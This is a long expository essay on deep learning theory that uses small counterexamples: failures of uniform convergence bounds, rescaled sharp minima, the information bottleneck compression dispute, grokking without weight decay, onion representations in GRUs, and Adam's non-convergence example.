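Uniform convergence avoids the problem by bounding the gap for every function in a class H at once. Let L(h) be the test error of a function h, and let L_S(h) be its error on a training set S. The uniform convergence bound is the smallest number ε_unif for which

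Pr[ |L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε_unif for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over random training sets. If the trained function belongs to H, its gap is at most ε_unif, however training chose it. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound close to 1 is vacuous.

If H contains every function a large network can represent, it includes functions that memorise S and fail on everything else, so the bound is vacuous. Theorists therefore restrict H to functions that training is likely to find, for example by limiting how far the weights can be from their starting values.

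Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some generalization bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits. Sixteen times as much data cut the test error by about 70% but multiplied two well-known bounds by more than six. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the bounds grow with that distance. The researchers updated the weights after every example in this experiment, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

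Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of H could rescue the method. The smallest class that still gives a guarantee contains only the functions that training actually produces. To define it, choose a collection of training sets that together have a probability of at least 1 − δ, and let h_S be the function that training produces from S. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound, ε_alg, is the smallest number for which some such collection satisfies

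|L(h_S) − L_S′(h_S)| ≤ ε_alg for every S and S′ in the collection.

The condition pairs the function learned from one training set with the examples in another. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which the second set is the worst possible one for that function.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and m is the number of training examples. The noise n consists of D independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

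A linear classifier computes w₁·(signal) + w₂·(noise) and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero. One pass of gradient steps with a learning rate of 1 adds y times the input for each example, which gives

w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = y₁n₁ + y₂n₂ + … + yₘnₘ.

The first part of the weights points in exactly the right direction, and the second is a sum of memorised noise.

The margin is the classifier's output multiplied by y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The signal always contributes 2mu·2u = 4. On a training example, the noise adds about 32, its squared length, because w₂ contains that example's noise vector. On a new example, the noise is independent of w₂, so its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), or about 1 if D = 1,000m.

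| Examples | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier fits the training set S perfectly and misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But it misclassifies every example in S′, the set made by keeping the signals and labels of S and reversing the sign of every noise number. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ was exactly as likely as S to be drawn as the training set.

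### Why the bound has to be close to 1

Suppose that δ is at most 1/4. A random training set S then falls outside the chosen collection with a probability of at most 1/4. The same is true of S′, because it has the same distribution. With a probability of at least 1/2, then, both are in the collection. For nearly every S, the classifier has a tiny test error and misclassifies all of S′, so at least one S meets all these conditions together. For that S, the test error is at most some small ε while the error on S′ is 1, and therefore

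ε_alg ≥ 1 − ε.

With D = 1,000m, this makes the bound at least 0.9999 for a classifier that is almost always right. Removing the training sets that cause this from the collection doesn't help, because every training set is the reversed version of another and the collection may leave out only a quarter of them.

The gap that defeats the bound is harmless, because the classifier does far worse on S′ than on new data. People usually worry about a network that does well on its training data and badly on new data. The definition takes the absolute value of the gap, so the bound is two-sided and covers both cases. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a one-sided bound, but point out that existing techniques bound both sides. They show that this includes PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to randomized classifiers and which theorists usually state as one-sided.

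A one-sided bound on their smallest class would be tiny. Every function in it has a test error of at most ε, so the test error can't exceed the training error by more than ε. But we know this only because we worked out the test error first, and a generalization bound is supposed to make that unnecessary.

Nagarajan and Kolter also limit their claim to training without explicit regularization. With weight decay, for example, uniform convergence may still work.

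### Two spheres and a very wide network

A linear classifier with a thousand noise dimensions per example is very different from the models used in deep learning, so Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The network had to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples, m, increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

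The bad dataset consists of the training points, each moved straight in or out to the other sphere and given the opposite label. Since the points are spread evenly over both spheres, this set again has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the bad dataset, even when there were about 60,000 of them. This was observed in particular trained networks, not proved in general, but given the observation, the argument from the linear case applies unchanged.

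Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary between classes that is simple on a large scale, with small irregularities around the training points. These irregularities hardly affect the test error but cause uniform convergence to fail.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) give a more specific cause in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*. They study ReLU networks whose only bias is a constant b added to the output. The output of such a network is b at the centre of the spheres and changes linearly with distance as the input moves straight out.

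Suppose that the correct outputs are +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, that the network fits its training data exactly, and that b = 5:

| Direction | Slope of the line | Output at radius 1 | Output at radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a training point on the inner sphere | −4 | 1 | 0.6 (wrong) |
| Of a training point on the outer sphere | −5.45 | −0.45 (wrong) | −1 |
| With no training point, and a slope in between | −4.75 | 0.25 | −0.23 |

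In this example, fitting a training point tilts the line just enough to give the wrong answer in the same direction on the other sphere. In a direction with no training point, a slope between those for the inner and outer training points gives the right sign at both radii. The network can therefore classify new points well and still misclassify every training point when it is moved to the other sphere.

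A line that falls from +1 at radius 1 to −1 at radius 1.1 must equal 21 at radius 0. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks and these radii, all the moved points are misclassified when b is below 10 and all are classified correctly when b is above 11. In their analysis, b grows with the number of training examples and with the initialization scale of the output bias. Increasing that scale removed the effect in theory and in an ordinary network with 1,000 units per layer.

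They conclude that the effect arises because only the radius carries information in this dataset, and that it does not directly transfer to other datasets. This makes the spheres much weaker evidence about networks trained on photographs. It doesn't affect the linear theorem, because the reversed examples of both classes there have margins of about −28, and a bias large enough to correct one class would make the other's margins even worse.

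### Bounding a simpler classifier instead

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts that uniform convergence fails when theorists apply it directly to the learned function h, and applies it to a surrogate q instead. The gap then splits into three parts:

L(h) − L_S(h) = [L(h) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) − L_S(h)].

A natural surrogate for the linear example is the same classifier with w₂ set to zero. The first part is then the probability that memorised noise spoils the prediction on a new example, which is the 4 in 100,000 given earlier. The surrogate has very few weights left, so uniform convergence gives a good bound on the middle part. The last part is zero because both classifiers fit the training data perfectly.

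Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered dropping w₂, but objected that a bound for the simplified classifier would not fully explain why the original one generalizes. The missing piece is the first part of the three-part formula. We got it by calculating how the noise in a new example interacts with w₂, not from uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that their method divides generalization into a portion that uniform convergence explains and a portion that it does not.

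They carry this out in full for linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where the learned function fits even the random errors in the training targets. Their surrogate is the function the same procedure would learn from targets without errors. It fits the actual training data less well, but under certain conditions on the inputs it belongs to a class whose largest gap shrinks to zero. Computing this surrogate would require knowing the errors, so it can be used in proofs but not in practice. Extending the argument to a trained network would still require finding a surrogate and showing that the network behaves like it on new data.

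### No bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limit that also applies to bounds that don't use uniform convergence. They consider any formula that estimates the test error from the training set and the learned function, and call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training method and every data distribution. They prove that no uniformly tight bound exists when the class of functions is rich enough compared with the amount of data.

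Suppose we label each of 1,000 photographs by a coin flip and use 500 of them for training. One training method happens to return the correct labels for all 1,000. Another returns the correct labels for the 500 training photographs and random labels for the rest, so its error on all 1,000 is about 25%. In both cases, the result is a random labelling that agrees with the training data. A formula that estimates the error from only the training data and the result can't distinguish the two cases, so it is typically wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in at least one of them.

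The general theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every formula of this kind has an error of about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

The formula might do better if it could also depend on the training method, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that when data is scarce, a method that learns some functions well can't have a bound that is tight for every possible target function. Their main example is parity, with fewer training examples than input bits. Consider a method that returns a parity from a certain subset whenever one fits the data. If the true parity is in that subset and the method finds it, the error is zero. If the true parity is outside the subset, one from the subset can still fit the training data, and then the error is 1/2, because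 any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. The training data may be identical in the two cases. For the methods they analyse, no estimate is within 0.25 of the true error with a probability above 86% for every parity, even given a complete description of the method.

This result is broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's, which concerned only uniform convergence, but it doesn't show that any particular bound is loose for stochastic gradient descent on photographs. The labels of real photographs aren't random, and a bound that used how they depend on the images could still be tight. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound specify the distributions or training methods for which it should be tight. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers, and about whether uniform tightness matters at all. Measuring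 error on held-out examples still gives a reliable estimate of the error on new data, but doesn't explain why that error is low.

### Making a minimum sharp without changing the network

The conjecture that flat minima generalize better goes back to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the training loss. A small shift in the loss surface should make little difference at a flat minimum but could raise the loss a lot at a sharp one. The most common measure of sharpness is the largest curvature at the minimum.

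In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show that this measure can change even when the network's function stays the same. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² already has this problem. At every minimum ab = 1, so the network computes f(x) = x. The largest curvature there is 2(a² + b²):

| a | b | Function | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 4 |
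| 10 | 0.1 | x | about 200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | x | about 20,000 |

These three networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalize equally well.

The same trick works with ReLUs, because relu(αz) = α relu(z) for any positive α. In the nine-number XOR network, we can multiply the weights and biases of the hidden units by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, and the network still computes XOR. But moving the first output weight by 0.1 now raises the average squared error by 1.5, compared with 0.015 before the rescaling. Dinh and colleagues prove that for almost any minimum of a ReLU network, some rescaling makes the largest curvature as large as we like. In deep networks, rescaling can make many of the curvatures large at once.

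Other measures fail too. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region in which the error stays about the same. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.01 wherever ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip gets thinner as a grows, but its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this measure. Another measure is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. For a distance of 0.1, this rise is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1).

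Dinh and colleagues thus refute the claim that a sharp minimum must generalize badly, at least for the usual definitions of sharpness. But they constructed their sharp minima by rescaling existing ones, and training might never end at such points. For example, gradient descent on the two-weight loss can't settle at (10, 0.1) if the learning rate is above 0.01, because the steps overshoot. Dinh and colleagues also note that the minima that generalized well in experiments tended to be flatter. Their examples are compatible with this correlation, but make it hard to define flatness in a way that would explain generalization.

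### Sharpness measures that ignore scale

Several researchers responded by defining sharpness so that rescaling has no effect. The best-known definition is adaptive sharpness, introduced by Kwon and colleagues in 2021. It measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes by up to a fixed fraction of its own size. If both weights of the two-weight network grow by 1%, ab rises from 1 to 1.0201 and the loss rises by 0.0004, whether the network started at (1, 1) or at (10, 0.1).

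Adaptive sharpness therefore avoids Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection, but it may still not predict test error. The early evidence came from small image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and more varied data. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower one, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

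| Models | Main differences between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image and text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate and other settings | Little on ImageNet; negative on sketches and other unusual images |
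| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets (convolutional networks) trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the outputs are normalized |

The BERT models are a particularly good test because they differed only in their random seeds, yet their error on one set of unusual sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict these differences in error.

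The ResNets show how the earlier studies could have found a strong correlation. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones tended to have higher test errors. This correlation did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different augmentation. They found that sharpness mainly tracks the learning rate, with higher rates leading to flatter minima. A high learning rate can help when training a network from scratch, but when fine-tuning CLIP it can damage features that the model learned from a much larger dataset. This would explain why the flatter versions did worse on sketches.

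Their experiments are good evidence against the general rule that flatter minima generalize better, though the rule may still hold in narrower settings. To find out why the general rule fails, they studied a toy model called a diagonal linear network. It multiplies each input xᵢ by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and adds up the results, so it computes a linear function with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably standardized data and a suitable scaling of the weight changes, the average rise in loss under random changes depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case rise depends only on the largest absolute value.

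Two networks can fit the same training data with different coefficients, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½). The coefficients sum to 1 in the first network and 2 in the second, so the first is flatter on average. The largest coefficient is 1 in the first and ½ in the second, so the second is flatter in the worst case. The average measure is the better guide if the true function depends on only a few of the inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on all of them about equally. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing something about the data that can't be determined from the loss surface. Even with the right measure, the rank correlation in an experiment with 200 such networks was only about 0.8.

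Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a similar dependence in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, flat minima provably generalize. In others, some of the flattest possible minima generalize badly, and training methods that seek flat minima produce networks that generalize badly too. In a third group of settings, such bad flat minima also exist, but the same methods still find networks that generalize. Flatness alone can't explain this third result, because the good and bad networks are equally flat.

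## Small networks as counterexamples to a proposed cause

Dinh and colleagues' sharp minima generalize well, which refutes the claim that good generalization requires a flat minimum. Schelling's checkerboard likewise refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. Both claims have the form "Y requires X," and a single system with Y but without X, however small, is enough to refute such a claim.

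Such a counterexample leaves open whether X causes Y elsewhere. Researchers also have to check that X is absent, which can be hard if they disagree about how to measure it.

### Generalization without compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that deep networks generalize because their layers discard information about the input. The mutual information I(X;T) between an input X and a layer's activity T is the average number of bits that T reveals about X. When the input fully determines the activity, this equals the entropy of T:

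I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of activity t. Their main task had 4,096 equally likely inputs. A layer that responds differently to each one carries 12 bits about the input, while a layer that reveals only a yes-or-no label carries at most one.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used small networks with tanh units, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. To estimate p(t), the distribution of a layer's outputs, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep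 learning.

That is weaker than a necessity claim. They also wrote that the finding should be tested on larger problems, and noticed that compression harmed a network trained on only 5% of the patterns, because its layers also lost information about the label. But they thought compression was probably a general property of training with stochastic gradient descent, and offered it as an explanation of deep learning's success in general. Such an explanation has to cover ReLU networks, which are among the most widely used.

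Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented in 2018, repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh. The estimated information about the input rose throughout training in the ReLU layers, and the network still generalized well. They also trained deep linear networks to imitate another linear network from noisy examples. Test error has an exact formula there, and so does mutual information if we assume that a fixed amount of noise is added to the hidden layer. Together with the original result, their experiments fill all four combinations:

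| | Generalizes well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| **Compresses** | Tanh network trained on most of the patterns | Tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| **Does not compress** | ReLU network; some linear networks | Linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

All these counterexamples were found by training, so gradient descent can reach their weights. Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks using the exact gradient instead of random batches and saw about the same compression. Compression therefore does not require the randomness of stochastic gradient descent either.

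### How bins can create compression

To find out where the compression came from, Saxe and colleagues analysed a model with one hidden unit, h = tanh(wx), where x follows a standard normal distribution. Here they varied the weight w by hand. With 30 bins, the estimated information works out as follows:

| Weight w | Estimated information about x, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
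| 100 | 1.2 |

At w = 0.01, nearly every output falls into one of the two middle bins. At w = 1, the outputs spread over all 30 bins. At w = 100, nearly all of them are so close to −1 or 1 that they land in the two end bins. A network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore seem to gain information and then lose it.

But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so in exact arithmetic the output determines every digit of x, and the true mutual information is infinite at all of these weights. ReLU has no upper limit, so as w grows, its positive outputs spread over more and more fixed-width bins and the estimate keeps rising.

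Mutual information is also finite if we assume added noise instead of bins, but it depends on more than the function the network computes. For example, suppose the two-weight network f(x) = abx has ab = 1, and noise with variance 1 is added to the hidden value ax. The mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + a²), which is 0.5 bits for a = 1 and 3.3 bits for a = 10, although both networks compute f(x) = x. Saxe and colleagues describe a similar family of linear networks. They compare compression to sharpness, another measure that may accompany generalization in some settings without causing it.

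### The reply about measurement

According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during public review of the paper by Saxe and colleagues that its authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". They also presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression, while another group found it with a new estimator.

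The reply matters because the ReLU network is a counterexample only if it really doesn't compress. But if the true quantity is infinite, a better estimator can't settle the question. Lorenzen and colleagues instead changed the networks. They rounded every activation to a small number of values during training. This made the rounding part of the computation, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Binning alone therefore doesn't explain the original observation, but the ReLU counterexample still holds.

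Saturation, where outputs pile up near −1 and 1, doesn't fully explain compression. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adjusted the estimator to the network's activity and found compression even without saturating units. But only compression in the last layer correlated with generalization. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

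The most careful recent test is by Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit they measured outputs 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite, but wide layers have too many possible patterns to estimate it reliably. With 10,000 images, they consider the estimate reliable for layers of up to about ten units. In much wider layers, every image produces its own pattern, and the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, regardless of the true value. They trained 375 networks and measured only the layers that were narrow enough. Most networks lost at least a quarter of their peak information by the end of training, but compressed networks did not consistently generalize better. The relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the amount of weight decay.

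Compression is common in some kinds of network and absent in others, and the evidence that it causes generalization is poor. Defenders have kept parts of the theory. A 2018 version of the original paper, reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still describes two phases. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that ReLU networks generalize without compression in the original sense, and defines a different measure under which compression phases reappear. Changing the measure is legitimate, but it creates a new hypothesis that needs its own evidence that compression helps.

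The more modest idea that networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs also still holds. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall. It discarded the irrelevant information while fitting the data, not in a separate phase.

### Grokking without weight decay

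Grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, has prompted a similar dispute. Early explanations relied on weight decay and shrinking weights. Liu and colleagues found that the size of the initial weights could control grokking, as Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) recount in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. Varma and colleagues suggested that training with weight decay eventually favours a generalizing circuit over a memorizing one.

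In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov obtained grokking without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. He trained a network with one hidden layer and no biases by gradient descent on the whole training set. It grokked consistently on many modular functions, given enough training time and a large enough share of the possible examples. (His hand-written weights for modular addition could not serve as a counterexample, because grokking happens during training.) Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and the overall size of its weights increased as it grokked, so grokking doesn't require shrinking weights either. Grokking under plain gradient descent also shows that the general cause is not an anomaly of adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which others had blamed.

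Kumar and colleagues propose a different cause, a late change from fixed to learned features. At first, a network f with weights w may stay close to its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradient at w₀ acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

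Multiplying the output by a large number α makes training lazier. Suppose f(w) = α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the output has to rise from 0 to 1. With α = 1, w has to grow to 1.41, and the derivative 2αw grows by 41%. With α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the derivative grows by 0.5%.

Their main toy model has D inputs and a target that depends on a single direction β:

y(x) = ½(β·x)².

The network averages the outputs of many units, each computing a linear term plus a quadratic term, and multiplies the average by α. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients for the squares and products. Lazy training must estimate most of them from data, so it needs on the order of D² examples. A network that can change its features only needs to learn the 100 entries of β, and on the order of D examples can be enough. With an intermediate amount of data, a lazy network can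 fit the training examples and still fail on new ones. If its features later turn towards β, the test error falls long after the training error did.

Kumar and colleagues tested this account's prediction by varying α. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed grokking. Lowering it also removed grokking in the one-layer transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues. These results are much better evidence for a cause than the counterexample alone, which only ruled out a rival explanation. They don't establish that all grokking arises this way, and Kumar and colleagues say that training with adaptive optimizers is less well understood. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) independently gives a rigorous analysis of both regimes.

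Kumar and colleagues describe Liu, Varma and their colleagues as using weight decay to explain grokking, but that is not the same as claiming that grokking requires it. Varma and colleagues' proposal concerned networks trained with weight decay and cross-entropy, a loss for classification, whereas the counterexamples used squared error and no weight decay. The proposal could still be correct for the networks it described.

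Weight decay still matters. Gromov found that regularization generally made grokking happen sooner and with less data. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights are associated with grokking because they make training lazy. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) adds to Gromov's setup a tiny penalty on the largest weight, to imitate a bias of Adam that might lead to grokking. By 2025, it had become standard in theoretical work to describe grokking as a shift from lazy to rich training, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of weight size unclear.

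### Sequences stored by size

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store features as directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks that seem to violate it. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that keep everything they remember in a single hidden vector. Each read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order.

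The smallest networks appear to mark a token's position by the size of its vector. Suppose that token *a* is (1, 0), token *b* is (0, 1), and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a*, *b*, *b* then becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11).

The first entry is larger, so the first token is *a*. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.11), so the second token is *b*, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is also *b*. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. We can't read the second token from any single direction, because as the first entry of the vector rises through its eight possible values, the second token goes from *b* to *a*, back to *b* and to *a* again.

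To find out how the trained networks stored tokens, the researchers changed part of the hidden vector and checked whether the output changed as predicted. A linear edit replaces the part of the vector assigned to one position, or to a pair of neighbouring tokens. An onion edit subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position.

| Size of hidden vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
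|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear edits that worked, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edits that worked, token pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edits that worked | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear edits might have failed because of the search method, but the same method succeeded on equally small networks that were trained without seeing their own previous outputs. Onion edits also work on the largest networks, even though those networks give each position its own part of the vector, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses the mechanism the edit assumes. The case for the onion in the small networks therefore also depends on the alternatives failing. Linear probes, which try to read the whole sequence from the vector at once, failed on the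 networks of size 64, while decoders that peeled off one token at a time succeeded.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends partly on what "linear" means. The onion vector is still a sum of one vector per token, so one could reasonably call it linear. Csordás and colleagues also require each position to have its own subspace, which one can read and change independently of the others. By that standard, these networks, which were trained rather than written by hand, are a counterexample to the strong claim that all features are linear.

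Csordás and colleagues take the strong claim, that all features are linear, from Smith (2024), who distinguished it from the weak claim that some features are. Few people may have defended the strong claim, but many interpretability methods, such as the sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues used, rely on it in practice because they can find only directions or subspaces. The counterexample shows that such methods can miss part of what a network represents. It does not refute the weak claim or the intermediate claim that most features are linear, and the larger GRUs support the weak claim.

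Defenders can also point out that the onion suits only a narrow task, recalling a sequence in order or in reverse. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it can't give access to arbitrary items. They tested only GRUs, but they suspect that language models might develop something similar, since those models also have to fit many features into vectors of limited size.

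## What a counterexample refutes when the claim is about typical cases

People who defend a general claim often answer a counterexample by saying that they meant only typical cases. This is sometimes a good answer, because few interesting claims about neural networks hold without exception, but it can also make the claim impossible to test. Whether it does depends on the form of the claim and on what "typical" means.

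### All, most, and neither

One counterexample refutes a claim of the form "every x has property C". A typical-case claim also needs a probability distribution P over the cases and a tolerance δ:

Pr[C(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from P.

A claim about typical cases says that a property holds with probability at least 1 − δ for cases drawn from a distribution P. Refuting it takes a set of counterexamples whose total probability under P is more than δ. A single counterexample rarely has that much probability, and even infinitely many may not. For example, gradient descent with small steps on the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² fails to reach a minimum from infinitely many starting points, but they all lie on one line, and a random start has probability zero of landing there.

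Suppose instead someone claims that at least 90% of random starts lead a 10-unit network to zero loss in Safran and Shamir's problem. About a third of their runs got stuck, so the claim is false. When the trained network had one extra unit, almost no runs got stuck, so the same claim about that larger network is almost certainly true.

Rare extreme cases can refute a claim about an average without refuting a claim about most cases. If an algorithm takes 10¹⁵ steps on one input in a million and 100 steps on every other input, it is fast on nearly all inputs, but its average is about a billion steps.

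Many claims in deep learning, such as "wide networks generalize", have no "all", no distribution P and no δ. Linguists call such sentences generics, which can be true despite many exceptions. For example, "ducks lay eggs" is true, although drakes and ducklings don't. A wide network trained on random labels doesn't generalize, but whether this counts against the claim depends on the choice of P. Random labels have almost no weight if P covers correctly labelled photographs, but they are typical if P makes every possible labelling equally likely.

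Some researchers prove that failures are common, not just that they exist. Gastpar and colleagues point out that for any generalization bound that ignores the training method and the data distribution, it is easy to construct one method and one distribution that make the bound vacuous. They also prove a stronger result for scarce data, that any such bound is inaccurate for at least 49% of the combinations of method and distribution they consider. If all those combinations count equally, this refutes the claim that such bounds are usually tight, but the combinations people use in practice may be very unusual.

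Even a failure that happens with high probability may not matter in practice. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent and Adam fail to reach a global minimum when training ReLU networks, and other researchers describe the result as holding with high probability. In the setting it covers, the result refutes the claim that training typically finds a global minimum, but not the claim that training typically finds a low loss, which is all that most users need.

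### How Adam can move the wrong way

Much of the long argument over a counterexample involving the training method Adam concerns the order of two quantifiers.

Adam adjusts its step size using past gradients. For a single weight x with gradient g_t at step t, it keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t m_t/√v_t.

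Here α_t is the step size, and β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how much weight the averages give to older values. Practical versions add a tiny constant to √v_t to avoid dividing by zero.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, restrict x to the interval from −1 to 1 and use linear losses whose slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. If C = 3, the slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the total loss is lowest at x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves 3 step sizes left and 2 right per cycle, so it ends up near x = −1.

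Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once the running average has settled into its cycle, Adam does this:

| Slope | v | Move, in multiples of the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The large slope raises v immediately, so Adam divides that slope by a large number. Its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the next steps, so Adam divides the small slopes by much less. The net movement is +0.68 per cycle, and x drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval.

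A value of 0.1 for β₂ is far from normal practice. With the usual 0.999, v hardly changes within a cycle, the moves are −1.57, +0.52 and +0.52, and Adam goes in the right direction. The direction changes when β₂ is about 0.47, so someone could dismiss the example because it depends on an unusual setting.

But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for every choice of β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some problem of this general kind. Their construction uses a longer cycle with a larger slope. For instance, the slope could be 100 once every 100 steps and −1 on the other 99. The correct point is again −1. With the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam moves about 0.10 step sizes in the wrong direction per cycle. The theorem also covers β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings used to train GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

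### Which comes first, the problem or the settings

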